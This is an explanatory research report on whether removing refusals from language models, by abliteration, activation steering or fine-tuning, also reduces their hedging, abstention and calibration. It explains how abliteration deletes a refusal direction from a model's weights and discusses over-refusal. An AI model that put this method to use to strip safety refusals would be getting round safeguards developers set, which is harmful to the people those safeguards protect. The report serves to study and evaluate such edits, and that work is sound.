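# How removing refusals from language models affects their hedging and expressed uncertainty

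## Refusal removal, hedging and calibration explained

Developers make a chat model by taking a large language model already trained on a large amount of text and training it further to hold a conversation and follow instructions. This further training also teaches the model to decline some requests, usually on grounds of harm or policy. A response that declines a request is called a refusal, and refusal removal is any change intended to stop a model refusing. In this report, the original model is the released chat model, and the edited model is the version without refusals.

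People who remove refusals from a language model mostly want its other behaviour to stay the same, but the edit may also make the model express less doubt. Besides refusing requests, chat models decline when they don't have an answer, and they soften claims with words such as "probably" or "I am not sure". If the edit affects this behaviour too, the edited model will present guesses as facts where the original would have marked them as guesses.

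### Why chat models refuse, and who wants them to stop

Developers want a chat model to be both helpful and harmless, but these aims conflict whenever a user asks for help with something harmful. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) describes the usual compromise as a model that obeys benign requests and refuses harmful ones.

Models learn to refuse largely from training data that pair instructions with responses, some of which are refusals. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) labelled more than 8,600 refusals from public training datasets as cases where the assistant either should not comply or cannot. Because models learn both kinds of refusal from the same data in the same phase of training, an edit aimed at one could plausibly disturb the other.

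The training also makes models turn away harmless requests that merely look dangerous, a fault that researchers call over-refusal. This alone gives ordinary users a reason to want refusals gone, and they can remove them whenever a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns a prompt into a response. The radio station WYSU (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 models whose makers had removed refusals by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched more widely and found 12,360 repositories connected with the removal of safety guardrails, but only 3,471 of them held original uncensored models. The others included compressed copies and merged models. The same search found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that build in, recommend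 or default to an uncensored model. *What Does Abliteration Actually Cost* reports that a single edited model had about 216,000 downloads.

Hobbyists, researchers and criminals all use models without refusals. Arditi's group removed refusals to learn how they work inside a model, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examines how criminals use uncensored models. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities also use them, because a refusal reveals little about what the model could have done. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, notes that a model's help to a terrorist can be observed only once the guardrails have failed, and it reports almost no guardrails in the edited open-weight models tested in a pilot benchmark. If removing refusals also changed how much doubt a model expresses, it would distort these evaluators' measurements, since an edited model that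 bluffs fluently can look more capable than it is to a rater who cannot check the answer.

### Three families of refusal removal

Weight edits make a one-time, permanent change to a model's published weights. The best-known weight edit, abliteration, is based on a finding by Arditi and colleagues about activations, the intermediate values a model computes as it processes a prompt. In 13 open chat models, activations differed along a single direction, called the refusal direction, between prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers. Abliteration changes the weights so that they no longer add to the activations along that direction.

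Steering changes a model's activations while it runs but leaves its weights unchanged, so the effect ends when the steering stops. Steering can cause refusals as well as remove them. When Arditi and colleagues shifted a model's activations towards refusal and asked it for the health benefits of yoga, it refused on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

Fine-tuning continues the training with new examples, typically of a model complying with requests. It doesn't target a single part of the model. It can weaken refusals even when the new examples are harmless and nobody meant to weaken them. The three families may therefore have different side effects, so if a model expresses less doubt after fine-tuning, that is only weak evidence that abliteration would do the same.

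### Refusing and not knowing

Suppose a vet has prescribed a dog prednisone, a steroid, at 5 milligrams per kilogram, and the owner asks a chat model how much to give. The question comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether models decline to answer when they should. Nobody can answer it without the dog's weight, which the owner has left out, so a good response points this out and asks for the weight. This is abstention, which means declining to answer because the answer is unknown or the question has none, not because the request is harmful.

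The same owner could run into every common reason for getting no answer.

| Reason | The owner's situation | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Asks how to poison a neighbour's dog | Refusal |
| Policy | Uses a chatbot whose operator has forbidden it to discuss doses | Refusal |
| No answer exists | Asks on what day the dog will die | Abstention |
| Missing information | Asks for the dose and leaves out the weight | Abstention |
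| Ignorance | Asks about a drug that reached the market after the model's training data ended | Abstention |

The literature does not use these terms consistently. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as any refusal to answer, including refusals of harmful requests. Under that definition, removing refusals lowers abstention by design, so a lower abstention rate is not evidence of a side effect. Kirichenko and colleagues exclude policy and safety refusals, which is more useful here, but under their definition an answer that includes caveats or covers only part of the question can also count as abstention.

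Published taxonomies classify the reasons for refusal in several ways. The most recent, from *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), draws on pragmatics, the study of how people use language with one another. It sorts refusals by the reason given in the response: no reason, a lack of capacity, the model's own policy, or an ethical objection to the request. Li's group sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and had another language model label the 3,200 responses, after checking its labels against 100 hand-coded ones. The models did not comply in 77% of the responses. Of these, 70% gave an ethical objection, 23% no reason, 6% a policy and 1% a lack of capacity.

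Li and colleagues looked for hedges that softened the refusal itself and found none in any of the 16 models, whose refusals were firm and explicit. Because removing these refusals removes no such hedges, a drop in hedging after the edit must mean that the model's answers have changed.

The harmful prompts are of little use for the lower rows of the table, and Li's capacity category combines missing tools with missing knowledge. According to Li and colleagues, *The Art of Saying No* (Brahman et al., 2024) extended the study of non-compliance to requests that are incomplete, unsupported or indeterminate, or that treat the model as a person. Von Recum and colleagues split missing information into four kinds: events after the training data ended, things nobody knows, facts that were on record but not in the training data, and context the user forgot to supply.

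They also stopped trying to make their categories mutually exclusive, since there can be several grounds for refusing one request. When a model answers a medical question with "ask your vet", for example, it may be following a rule against professional advice, or it may have no basis for an answer, and the wording is the same in both cases. Models also seem to lack a clear boundary for when to refuse. In the study by Li and colleagues, non-compliance was near-universal for violent crime but only 47% for specialised advice, which includes medicine.

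Labelling schemes can erase the distinction between refusals and honest non-answers. The codebook of *CompOrca* (2026), a project that labels training data for compliance, classes both a redirection to a professional and the reply "the passage does not say" as non-compliance, as it would a harm refusal. It classes a confidently wrong answer as compliance. These labels suit a study of compliance, but using them to select only compliant examples for fine-tuning would remove the honest non-answers along with the refusals and keep the confident errors.

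### Warranted doubt, needless doubt and false certainty

The owner then gives the dog's weight, gets the dose, and returns a week later to ask whether the drug is making the dog drink far more than usual.

One possible answer is "Probably. Prednisone often makes dogs thirsty, but diabetes and kidney disease do too, and a vet can test for those." The word "probably" is a hedge, a word or phrase that marks a claim as less than certain. It is warranted because the cause is uncertain, and it gives the owner information she can act on. A second answer is "Prednisone may possibly be a steroid, and some people feel that steroids could perhaps affect thirst, but it is hard to say." This answer has more hedges but is less useful, because it expresses doubt about an established fact, that prednisone is a steroid. A model that does this habitually is over-hedging. A third answer is "It's the prednisone.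 There is nothing to check." If the dog turns out to have diabetes, the model has made a false assertion, a false claim stated as fact. Even if the drug was the cause and the answer was right, its certainty was unjustified.

A model can also express its uncertainty as a number, such as "80% likely", which is called stated confidence. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that users seldom ask for such a number, so most people encounter a model's uncertainty through hedges. To compare the two forms, Tao's group had people rate how much confidence hedged sentences convey, on a scale from 0 to 100.

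Calibration is the agreement between a model's expressed confidence and how often its answers are right. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them should be correct. Judging calibration requires many answers with known outcomes, not a single reply. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and says "60%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help readers tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Tao and colleagues therefore also measure what they call discriminability, which is whether confidence is higher on correct answers than on wrong ones.

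Readers respond to where hedges fall. In one experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers put hedges on exactly the turns where an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of the wrong turns dropped from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns barely changed. In a second condition, the system placed its own hedges, and 69% of them fell on errors. Acceptance fell from 87% to 49% when it hedged a correct turn, and rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, when it failed to hedge an error. The paper reports that the differences in this second condition were not statistically significant, so they suggest but do not establish that misplaced hedges make people less likely to accept correct turns.

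### What an edit might take away

A model that stops refusing may also stop saying that it does not know, and there is some evidence both for and against this. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) removed the direction associated with safety refusals from three fairly small chat models. The models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, indeterminate, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as if to a person. Removing the direction therefore also eliminated many of the non-safety refusals, but far from all of them.

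*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) offers a more direct hint. It compared original and abliterated versions of two models on weekly guesses about whether Polish shares would rise or fall. The original models never refused the task, so abliteration had no refusals to remove. Even so, both abliterated models used fewer uncertainty words than the originals when the prompt made them argue against their own guess. The finding is exploratory and comes from a draft by a single independent researcher, who settled the list of uncertainty words only after the runs.

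A clear fall in expressed doubt after refusal removal would not show whether the model had lost its ability to recognize uncertainty or only its tendency to express it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length can register internally that a problem has no solution without stating this in their output. An edited model might likewise still recognize uncertainty but no longer express it. Either loss would mislead the user, but the two may need different fixes.

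A drop in hedging can make a model's unhedged answers more or less reliable, depending on which answers lose their hedges. Suppose a model answers 100 medical questions, gets 30 wrong, and hedges 40 of its answers, of which 25 are wrong and 15 are right. A person who trusts only the 60 unhedged answers will be misled 5 times, or once in twelve. Two different edits each cut the number of hedged answers from 40 to 25 and leave the answers otherwise unchanged. The first edit removes the hedges from the 15 right answers, so 5 of the 75 unhedged answers are wrong, a slight improvement to one in fifteen. The second removes them from 15 wrong answers, so 20 of the 75 are wrong, more than one in four. A count of hedging words would give both edited models the same score.

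## Why refusal and expressed doubt may be linked inside a model

Before testing an edited model, it helps to predict which expressions of doubt the edit could remove, and on which questions. The simplest hypothesis is that refusal and expressed doubt depend on overlapping directions in the model's activations. If so, deleting the refusal direction also deletes part of the direction that expressed doubt depends on, and expressed doubt should change when the refusals are removed.

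### What deleting one direction does to another

A model's activations at each step form a list of numbers, 2,560 of them in Qwen3-4B, a small open chat model. This list is a vector, an arrow in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction is an arrow of length one. Multiplying an activation *a* and a direction *r* entry by entry and adding up the products gives a single number, *r·a*, which measures how far *a* extends along *r*. If *r* is the refusal direction, a high value means that the prompt resembles those the model refuses.

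Abliteration deletes this component from the activation:

*a′ = a − (r·a)r*

Because *r* has length one, *r·a′* is zero for every prompt, so the model can no longer use the direction *r* to distinguish prompts it should refuse from other prompts.

Now suppose that a second direction of length one, *u*, carries doubt: the higher *u·a*, the more the model hedges. After the edit, the doubt reading is

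*u·a′ = u·a − c(r·a)*

where *c* is the cosine similarity between *u* and *r*. It is 1 when two directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

As an illustration, suppose *r·a* is 2 for a prompt. If *c* is +0.3, the edit lowers the doubt reading by 0.6, and the model should hedge less. If *c* is −0.3, the reading rises by 0.6, and the model should hedge more. If *c* is 0, the reading doesn't change. The same edit could therefore make one model more confident and another less confident, as Fafuła observed in two model families.

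The size of the effect also depends on the prompt. A trivia question that is far from triggering a refusal may have an *r·a* close to zero, so even a large overlap changes the doubt reading little. A medical question may have a higher value. If *r·a* is negative, the effect reverses. Steering, by contrast, typically subtracts the same amount, *kr*, on every prompt, which changes the doubt reading by −*kc* even on trivia questions. Abliteration and steering could therefore have different side effects even when they use the same direction.

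A cosine of 0.3 is far larger than chance would produce in 2,560 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) compared the refusal direction with a direction for a persona, a character that the model adopts. The cosine was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, while random directions stayed below 0.05 in size. Negative overlaps about as large as the one in the example therefore occur in real models, although this evidence is for a persona and not for doubt.

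The formula covers only the immediate effect on one activation. Later layers transform the result and can link directions that are at right angles to each other. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found a second refusal direction at right angles to the usual one, yet deleting either weakened the other in later layers. The paper therefore proposed a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if deleting one leaves the other equally strong in the activations at every layer. Several refusal directions came close to passing. The usual refusal direction is therefore one of several, and each may overlap differently with doubt.

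### One knob, many reasons

Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance. Six categories cover harm, content policy and unqualified professional advice, and a seventh covers over-refusal. The other four are incomplete requests, indeterminate requests, requests beyond the model's abilities, and "humanizing" requests that treat the model as a person. The incomplete and indeterminate categories are the most relevant to abstention because their prompts leave out information or have no definite answer. The humanizing category is partly relevant because some of its prompts ask for exact predictions of the future.

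In Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model, the directions were clearly distinct, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. Random variation in the prompts cannot explain the differences, because directions computed from fresh samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95. The main safety direction had cosines of only 0.13 to 0.31 with the four non-safety directions, but a safety direction computed from a different dataset had cosines of 0.55 to 0.72 with the same four. The overlap between refusal and admitting ignorance therefore depends heavily on which prompts define "refusal". Two people who abliterate the same model with different prompts may get different side effects.

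Despite these differences, steering along any of the directions had much the same effect on how often Gemma refused. At the strongest setting, each direction made it refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the benign ones. Joad's group compares this to a single control knob. But in Qwen-7B, steering along the direction for incomplete requests left both rates near 50%, where the test was designed to start.

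The model's stated reason for refusing depended on the steering direction. When Joad's group steered Gemma along the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of its responses to harmful prompts cited missing or unclear information. Along the humanizing direction, all of them cited the model's limitations. The group then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a core set of features common to all 11 categories and a larger set specific to some of them.

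A common core would explain how an edit aimed at refusals of harmful requests could also reduce admissions of ignorance. However, the knob finding applies to increasing refusals. When the researchers deleted the direction for a single category from Gemma, at most 14% of its refusals across the whole test set disappeared. It is evidently easier to make a model refuse by pushing it along one direction than to stop it from refusing by deleting one.

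### Harm and ignorance in matched prompts

Harmful requests and unanswerable questions usually differ in topic and wording, as well as in the reason for declining them. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled for topic and wording with 213 sets of four prompts. Each set has one prompt about something fictional or unverifiable, one asking for something harmful or private, and an answerable counterpart to each with nearly the same wording. In three chat models and three variants with extra refusal training, the direction for refusals due to lack of knowledge and the direction for safety refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

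These values are much higher than most of Joad's, which may be partly because the studies were designed differently. Son's group reports the best-aligned layer, while Joad's group used one fixed layer. Son's unanswerable prompts also share sensitive topics with the harmful ones, such as how to find someone's phone number, so they may also trigger some of the safety response.

Son and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. A probe trained to recognize safety refusals could also tell unanswerable prompts from answerable ones with 80 to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on the unanswerable prompts was only 58 to 63% accurate on safety, where guessing would give 50%. The safety signal seems to contain much of what makes a model decline in general, whereas the ignorance signal is more specialized. If so, deleting the safety direction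 could remove much of the tendency to abstain. The researchers also found that signals specific to each reason for declining appear mainly in later layers, so the model might still represent a question as unanswerable after losing the tendency to decline it.

Probes only show what information is present in a model, while steering comes closer to showing what the model uses. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, steered Qwen3-4B along directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harm. They built the directions from pairs of prompts that differ in a single slot. For missing knowledge, one prompt asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the other asks who wrote a novel that does not exist. Subtracting a direction in the middle layers made the model decline less often, and steering along one direction also affected how often it declined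 for the other reasons. Random directions had no effect.

This is the most direct evidence that refusing and abstaining share mechanisms, but it comes mainly from one small model. It also provides little information about hedging, because Itai's group used AbstentionBench's broad notion of abstention, so a hedged answer and an outright "I don't know" may have received the same label.

### Doubt as a direction of its own

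In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied the whole range of expressed doubt, from flat assertion to "I don't know". They had three chat models answer short factual questions and asked a larger model to score how uncertain each answer sounded. For each model, they computed a direction for verbal uncertainty by taking the difference between its average activations on the questions with the most and least uncertain answers. Adding this direction to the activations made all three models sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A direction computed from one set of questions also worked on two other sets.

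The group compared this expressed doubt with what they call semantic uncertainty, which they measured by asking a model the same question several times, grouping the answers by meaning and calculating how widely they were spread. The two kinds of uncertainty often did not match. In Llama 3.1, their correlation was 0.59 on one set of questions and 0.05 on another. Original models can therefore give confident-sounding answers that change from one attempt to the next, and a tester who finds this in an edited model cannot attribute it to the edit without checking the original.

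Ji and colleagues then used the direction to bring the wording closer to the semantic uncertainty. Averaged over the three sets of questions, confident false answers from Llama 3.1 fell from 32.4% to 22.3%, while correct answers fell only from 48.5% to 46.4%. An intervention can therefore change how much doubt a model expresses with little effect on how often it is correct. Removing refusals could make answers more assertive while leaving the model's knowledge in place.

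The cosine between Ji's direction and the refusal direction would be a natural estimate of *c*, but it would be hard to interpret. Ji's scale treats "I don't know" as a very uncertain answer, so the direction partly reflects declining to answer. If the overlap with refusal comes only from that part, as it might, removing the refusal direction could reduce abstentions without changing how often the model uses words like "probably".

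Hedging may depend on a small set of features. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes an experiment that suppressed 20 features linked to expressing possibility. On 206 prompts that the model had handled correctly, it almost stopped expressing uncertainty and made confident statements instead. Suppressing 20 random features had no effect, and neither did suppressing 20 features linked to necessity on prompts that called for a definite statement. The model seems to make assertions by default and to express doubt when a few features override that default. A narrow edit could therefore eliminate hedging if it affected those features, but the experiment doesn't show that they are near the refusal direction.

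Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to find directions that indicate whether a model recognizes a person, film or other entity. Steering along these directions made a chat model decline questions about entities it knew, or invent facts about unknown ones when it would otherwise have declined. The autoencoders were trained on the model before its chat training, so the directions existed before it learned to refuse as a chat assistant. This suggests that chat training connected an existing signal of ignorance to refusal. Removing refusals might break that connection but leave the signal intact.

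A model may also have more than one such signal. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), researchers trained models to decline questions that had produced one class of false answers. The models then declined only 28% of the questions that had produced a second class. Treating doubt as a single direction *u* is therefore a simplification, and an edit could remove one kind of admission of doubt while leaving another intact.

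### Does more truth mean less refusal?

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on to make Llama-3-8B answer falsely, derived a direction from it, and steered the original model the opposite way. At the strongest setting, the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 14.4% to 26.1%, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one safety benchmark also rose, from 0.8% to 74.8%. The researchers traced the link to attention heads, components that pass information between positions in the text. Some heads contributed to both false answers and refusals.

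When Wollschläger's group deleted the usual refusal direction from seven models, all seven scored lower on TruthfulQA, although a simple reading of Mahmoud's results suggests that removing refusals should make a model more truthful. A strong push away from false answers may weaken refusals even if deleting the refusal direction doesn't make answers truer. Mahmoud's results also concern whether answers are false, not whether the model expresses doubt about them. They support the idea of shared components but don't show whether *c* is positive or negative.

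### Other explanations for a loss of doubt

If an edited model clearly hedged less, the cause could be an overlap between refusal and expressed doubt inside the model, but other causes are possible. The edit might have made the model more compliant in general, so that it gives users the answer they seem to want. It might also have changed the model's style or simply damaged the model. Each explanation leads to different predictions.

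| Explanation | What should happen after the edit |
|---|---|
| Overlap between refusal and doubt | Doubt changes most on questions where *r·a* is largest, with the sign that *c* predicts. Deleting a random direction does not reproduce the change. |
| General shift towards compliance | The model abstains less and accepts more of the user's false assumptions. When told to point out uncertainty, it does so at least as readily as the original. |
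| Change of style | Hedging words become rarer on easy and hard questions alike. Stated confidence and abstention stay the same. |
| Plain damage | Errors increase on unrelated tasks too. Random edits of similar size cause similar losses. |

Joad's single knob could reflect a general shift towards compliance, because steering raised or lowered refusals of harmful and benign prompts together. Instructing the model to express doubt should help to test this. A model that has become more obedient will follow the instruction, while a model that has lost part of its doubt signal should still hedge too little, or hedge on the wrong answers.

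The persona study gives some reason to think that style may affect hedging. The refusal and persona directions have a cosine of −0.28, so deleting the refusal direction raises the projection onto the persona direction wherever *r·a* is positive. This could change the model's tone throughout an answer. A model with a blunter tone might drop "probably" but still say "60%" when asked for a number.

The evidence on damage is mixed. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports that abliteration changed scores for general knowledge, common sense and instruction-following by at most one point, while TruthfulQA fell by 7.1 points. Broad damage should have lowered the other scores too. Wollschläger's group found that the TruthfulQA loss also depends on which direction is deleted. In Gemma 2 9B, deleting the usual refusal direction reduced the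 score from 61.1 to 52.8, but deleting another direction that also controlled refusal reduced it only to 56.7. Some of the loss therefore comes from other effects of deleting the direction rather than from the absence of refusals.

In the court study, the edit seems to have improved summaries of criminal cases. The original model sometimes left out crucial details of the offence that the edited model kept. An edit can therefore make a model more faithful to its source on one task while lowering its truthfulness score on another.

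These explanations can all be true at once. An edit might slightly reduce a doubt signal, make the model more likely to answer, and change its tone. A tester can then only estimate how much each effect contributes, and needs more than one kind of question to do so.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured how much refusal overlaps with hedging, or with a truth direction, in an original model and then checked whether that overlap predicted the change in expressed doubt after refusal removal. Joad's study comes closest. It measured overlaps between kinds of refusal and then deleted a safety direction, but it counted refusals, not hedges. Its results for Gemma allow a rough check of the geometric prediction. The original Gemma declined all 47 test prompts in each category.

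| Type of request | Cosine with the main safety direction | Still declined after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 0.13 | 34% |
| Humanizing | 0.23 | 45% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 0.30 | 45% |
| Indeterminate | 0.31 | 45% |

Incomplete requests kept the fewest refusals, although their direction is furthest from the safety direction. If overlap alone decided the outcome, they should have kept the most. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the difference between 34% and 45% is only about five prompts, and the deleted direction may not be exactly the one used to compute the cosines. The value of *r·a* may also have differed between categories, and the prediction depends on it as much as on *c*.

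The same paper shows how much the side effects can vary. With a different safety direction, Gemma lost 96% of its refusals in the safety and policy categories but only 25% in the four non-safety categories. With the same kind of direction, Qwen-7B lost 92% and 76%. Whether abstention largely survived refusal removal therefore depended on the model.

To test the overlap hypothesis directly, researchers could record *c* and *r·a* for each question in the original model. Before looking at the edited model's answers, they would use these values to predict which answers will express more doubt and which will express less.

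## What the usual checks measure and what they miss

People who release or evaluate an edited model usually count how many harmful requests it still refuses, run a few standard benchmarks, and check how far its word predictions have moved from the original model's. They seldom look at directions inside the model. An edited model can pass all the usual checks even if it no longer gives answers such as "I don't know", because few of the questions call for such an answer and most scoring rules give no credit for one.

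### Refusal rate

Testers check whether removing refusals worked by measuring the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Because the test includes only harmful requests, it doesn't show how the model responds when a dog owner asks for a medication dose without giving the dog's weight.

Some ways of counting refusals also count answers with caveats as refusals. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, sent 100 harmful prompts to each edited model and counted a response as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list, such as "sorry", "I cannot", "as an AI" or "illegal". Young checked the list on 900 responses from six abliterated models, using a separate classifier that distinguishes refusals from disclaimers, which are answers with a caveat. The list flagged about 250 responses as refusals, but the classifier labeled only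 28 of them as refusals and most of the rest as disclaimers. A stricter list, without general words such as "illegal", flagged only 29 responses and missed 28 of the 39 that the classifier labeled as refusals.

The classifier makes mistakes too, so these figures measure disagreement between two methods, not the true error of either. Even so, an edit that only removed caveats from answers would lower the refusal rate on a phrase list and look like a success. Many of those caveats are warnings about the law or ethics, which have little to do with uncertainty. Others are honest admissions of a limit, such as "As an AI, I can't examine your dog," which contains a phrase from Young's list.

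### Multiple-choice tests

MMLU tests knowledge and reasoning in 57 academic subjects, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Testers usually run both with software that reads the probability the model gives to each option and takes the highest as its answer. The model writes no text, so it can't hedge in words, and "I don't know" is not normally among the options.

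Multiple-choice accuracy also doesn't measure how sure the model is. Suppose the original model gives 28% to one of four options and 24% to each of the others, so it is almost guessing, while the edited model gives the same option 97% and the others 1% each. Both models get a point if that option is right and no points if it is wrong. An edit could therefore make the model nearly certain of every answer it had almost guessed, without changing its score.

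Young compared four abliteration tools on sixteen chat models, but only the test of which tools would run on which models covered all sixteen. The refusal rates and KL values come from eight models edited with one tool, and the changes in benchmark scores come from three models, each edited with three tools. Across those nine edited models, MMLU changed by at most 1.6 points and HellaSwag by at most 1.5, so the edits left most of the models' knowledge intact. The study did not test truthfulness, abstention or calibration, so it is unknown whether the edited models still expressed uncertainty.

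### Why guessing raises accuracy

In other benchmarks the model writes an answer, and a grader marks it right or wrong. The model can abstain on these, but it usually scores nothing for doing so.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and both the original and the edited model know the answers to 60. On the other 40, the original says "I don't know" 25 times and gives a wrong answer 15 times. The edited model never abstains. It gets the same 15 questions wrong and guesses on the other 25, getting 4 right. Its accuracy is 64%, against 60% for the original, so a leaderboard would show an improvement. But it gives 36 wrong answers, compared with the original's 15. If the grader takes off one point for each wrong answer, the original scores 60 − 15 = 45 and the edited model scores 64 − 36 = 28.

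Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a right answer scores one point and everything else scores zero, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is, because even a poor guess might be right. They compare two imaginary models, one that signals its uncertainty correctly and a similar one that always guesses when unsure. The second scores higher. They were explaining why ordinary training and testing encourage models to bluff, and did not study refusal removal. But an edit that removes admissions of ignorance would turn the first model into something like the second.

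The same researchers looked at how ten widely used benchmarks score "I don't know". Nine gave it no credit, including MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading guide suggests that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing false claims. Some of the ten are also graded by a language model, which occasionally marks a wrong guess as correct, and this would further favor models that guess.

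Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold *t*, tell the model about it, and take off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. Since "I don't know" scores zero, the model should answer only when it is more confident than the threshold. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of one point, and 90% gives a penalty of nine. For 75%, the paper lists a penalty of two points, but its own formula gives three.

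The table applies these penalties to the answers in the example.

| Points lost per wrong answer | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy only) | 60 | 64 |
| 1 | 45 | 28 |
| 3 | 15 | −44 |
| 9 | −75 | −260 |

The edited model gets 4 of its 25 extra guesses right (16%), so it scores worse than the original at any threshold above 16%. The table keeps the answers fixed, but a model given the penalty should abstain more as the penalty rises. The original could therefore avoid its score of −75 if it followed the instruction well.

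OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model is two points more accurate, but if each wrong answer loses a point, it scores −51 and the newer one −4. Neither model is an edited version of the other, so the comparison illustrates the scoring problem rather than an effect of removing refusals.

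Testers can avoid the problem by reporting the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, which doesn't require a new benchmark. Readers can then see whether a gain in accuracy came from knowledge or from guessing.

### Mathematics and reasoning

GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic, and the grader checks the final number. The problems are meant to have definite answers, so the test doesn't penalize a model that has started answering too readily. GSM8K can detect damage to reasoning, but a good score is not evidence that the model still abstains when it should.

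Abliteration lowered the math scores of some of Young's models. Changes ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8. The largest loss was in Yi-1.5-9B, which fell from 70.9% to 52.1% with one tool but improved slightly with another. Young made each edited model only once, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary if someone repeated the edit. However, the standard error was only about 1.3 points, so chance in the choice of problems can't explain a loss that large.

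Losses may be more common in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, deleted a refusal direction from four open reasoning models and tested them on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and difficult reasoning puzzles. With two exceptions, scores fell, typically by 5 to 30% of their original value. A model that had solved 60% of the problems would solve between 42% and 57% afterwards.

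These losses matter for calibration, which the tests don't measure. Suppose the original model's stated confidence is 80% and 80% of its answers are right. If editing cuts its accuracy by a quarter, to 60%, and its stated confidence stays at 80%, the model has become overconfident without any change in how it expresses doubt. A clear fall on a reasoning test is therefore a reason to check the model's confidence on the same questions.

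A lower score on a reasoning test doesn't always mean that the model reasons less well, because some edited models get stuck in their chain of thought and never reach an answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues found more unfinished responses after the edit in six of eight comparisons, and in the worst case the share rose from 2.4% to 39.9%. Their counts come from harmful prompts, so they don't show how much of the drop in reasoning scores is due to unfinished answers.

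Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, a model card from August 2026, separates the two effects. Model cards are the pages that describe files on Hugging Face, and like most of them, this one has not been peer reviewed. It compares Google's Gemma 4 12B with twelve versions that other people edited to remove refusals. One edited version scored 66.9% on GSM8K, down from the original's 82.0%, but 24% of its responses never reached an answer, compared with 7.6% for the original. On the problems each model finished, the edited version scored 88.0% and the original 88.7%.

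The card treats this as evidence that the edit did not harm the model's mathematical ability. That is plausible, but the problems the edited model left unfinished may have been mostly the hardest ones, which would inflate its score on the rest. A test of expressed uncertainty should count unfinished answers separately, because many grading schemes score an empty response the same as "I don't know", even though running out of space is not an expression of doubt.

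### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text that someone else wrote. The tester feeds in the text and records the probability that the model gave to each next word before seeing it. (Strictly, models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words.) For *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. If the edit has damaged the model's language ability, perplexity rises.

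Hedges make up so little of most texts that losing them barely affects perplexity. Suppose one word in a thousand is a hedge, and the edited model gives each hedge a tenth of the probability that the original gave it. It would rarely write "probably" where the original would have. But the average log-probability per word falls by only ln(10)/1000, or about 0.0023, which raises a perplexity of 10 to 10.02. A slight improvement in predicting the other 999 words would offset this increase.

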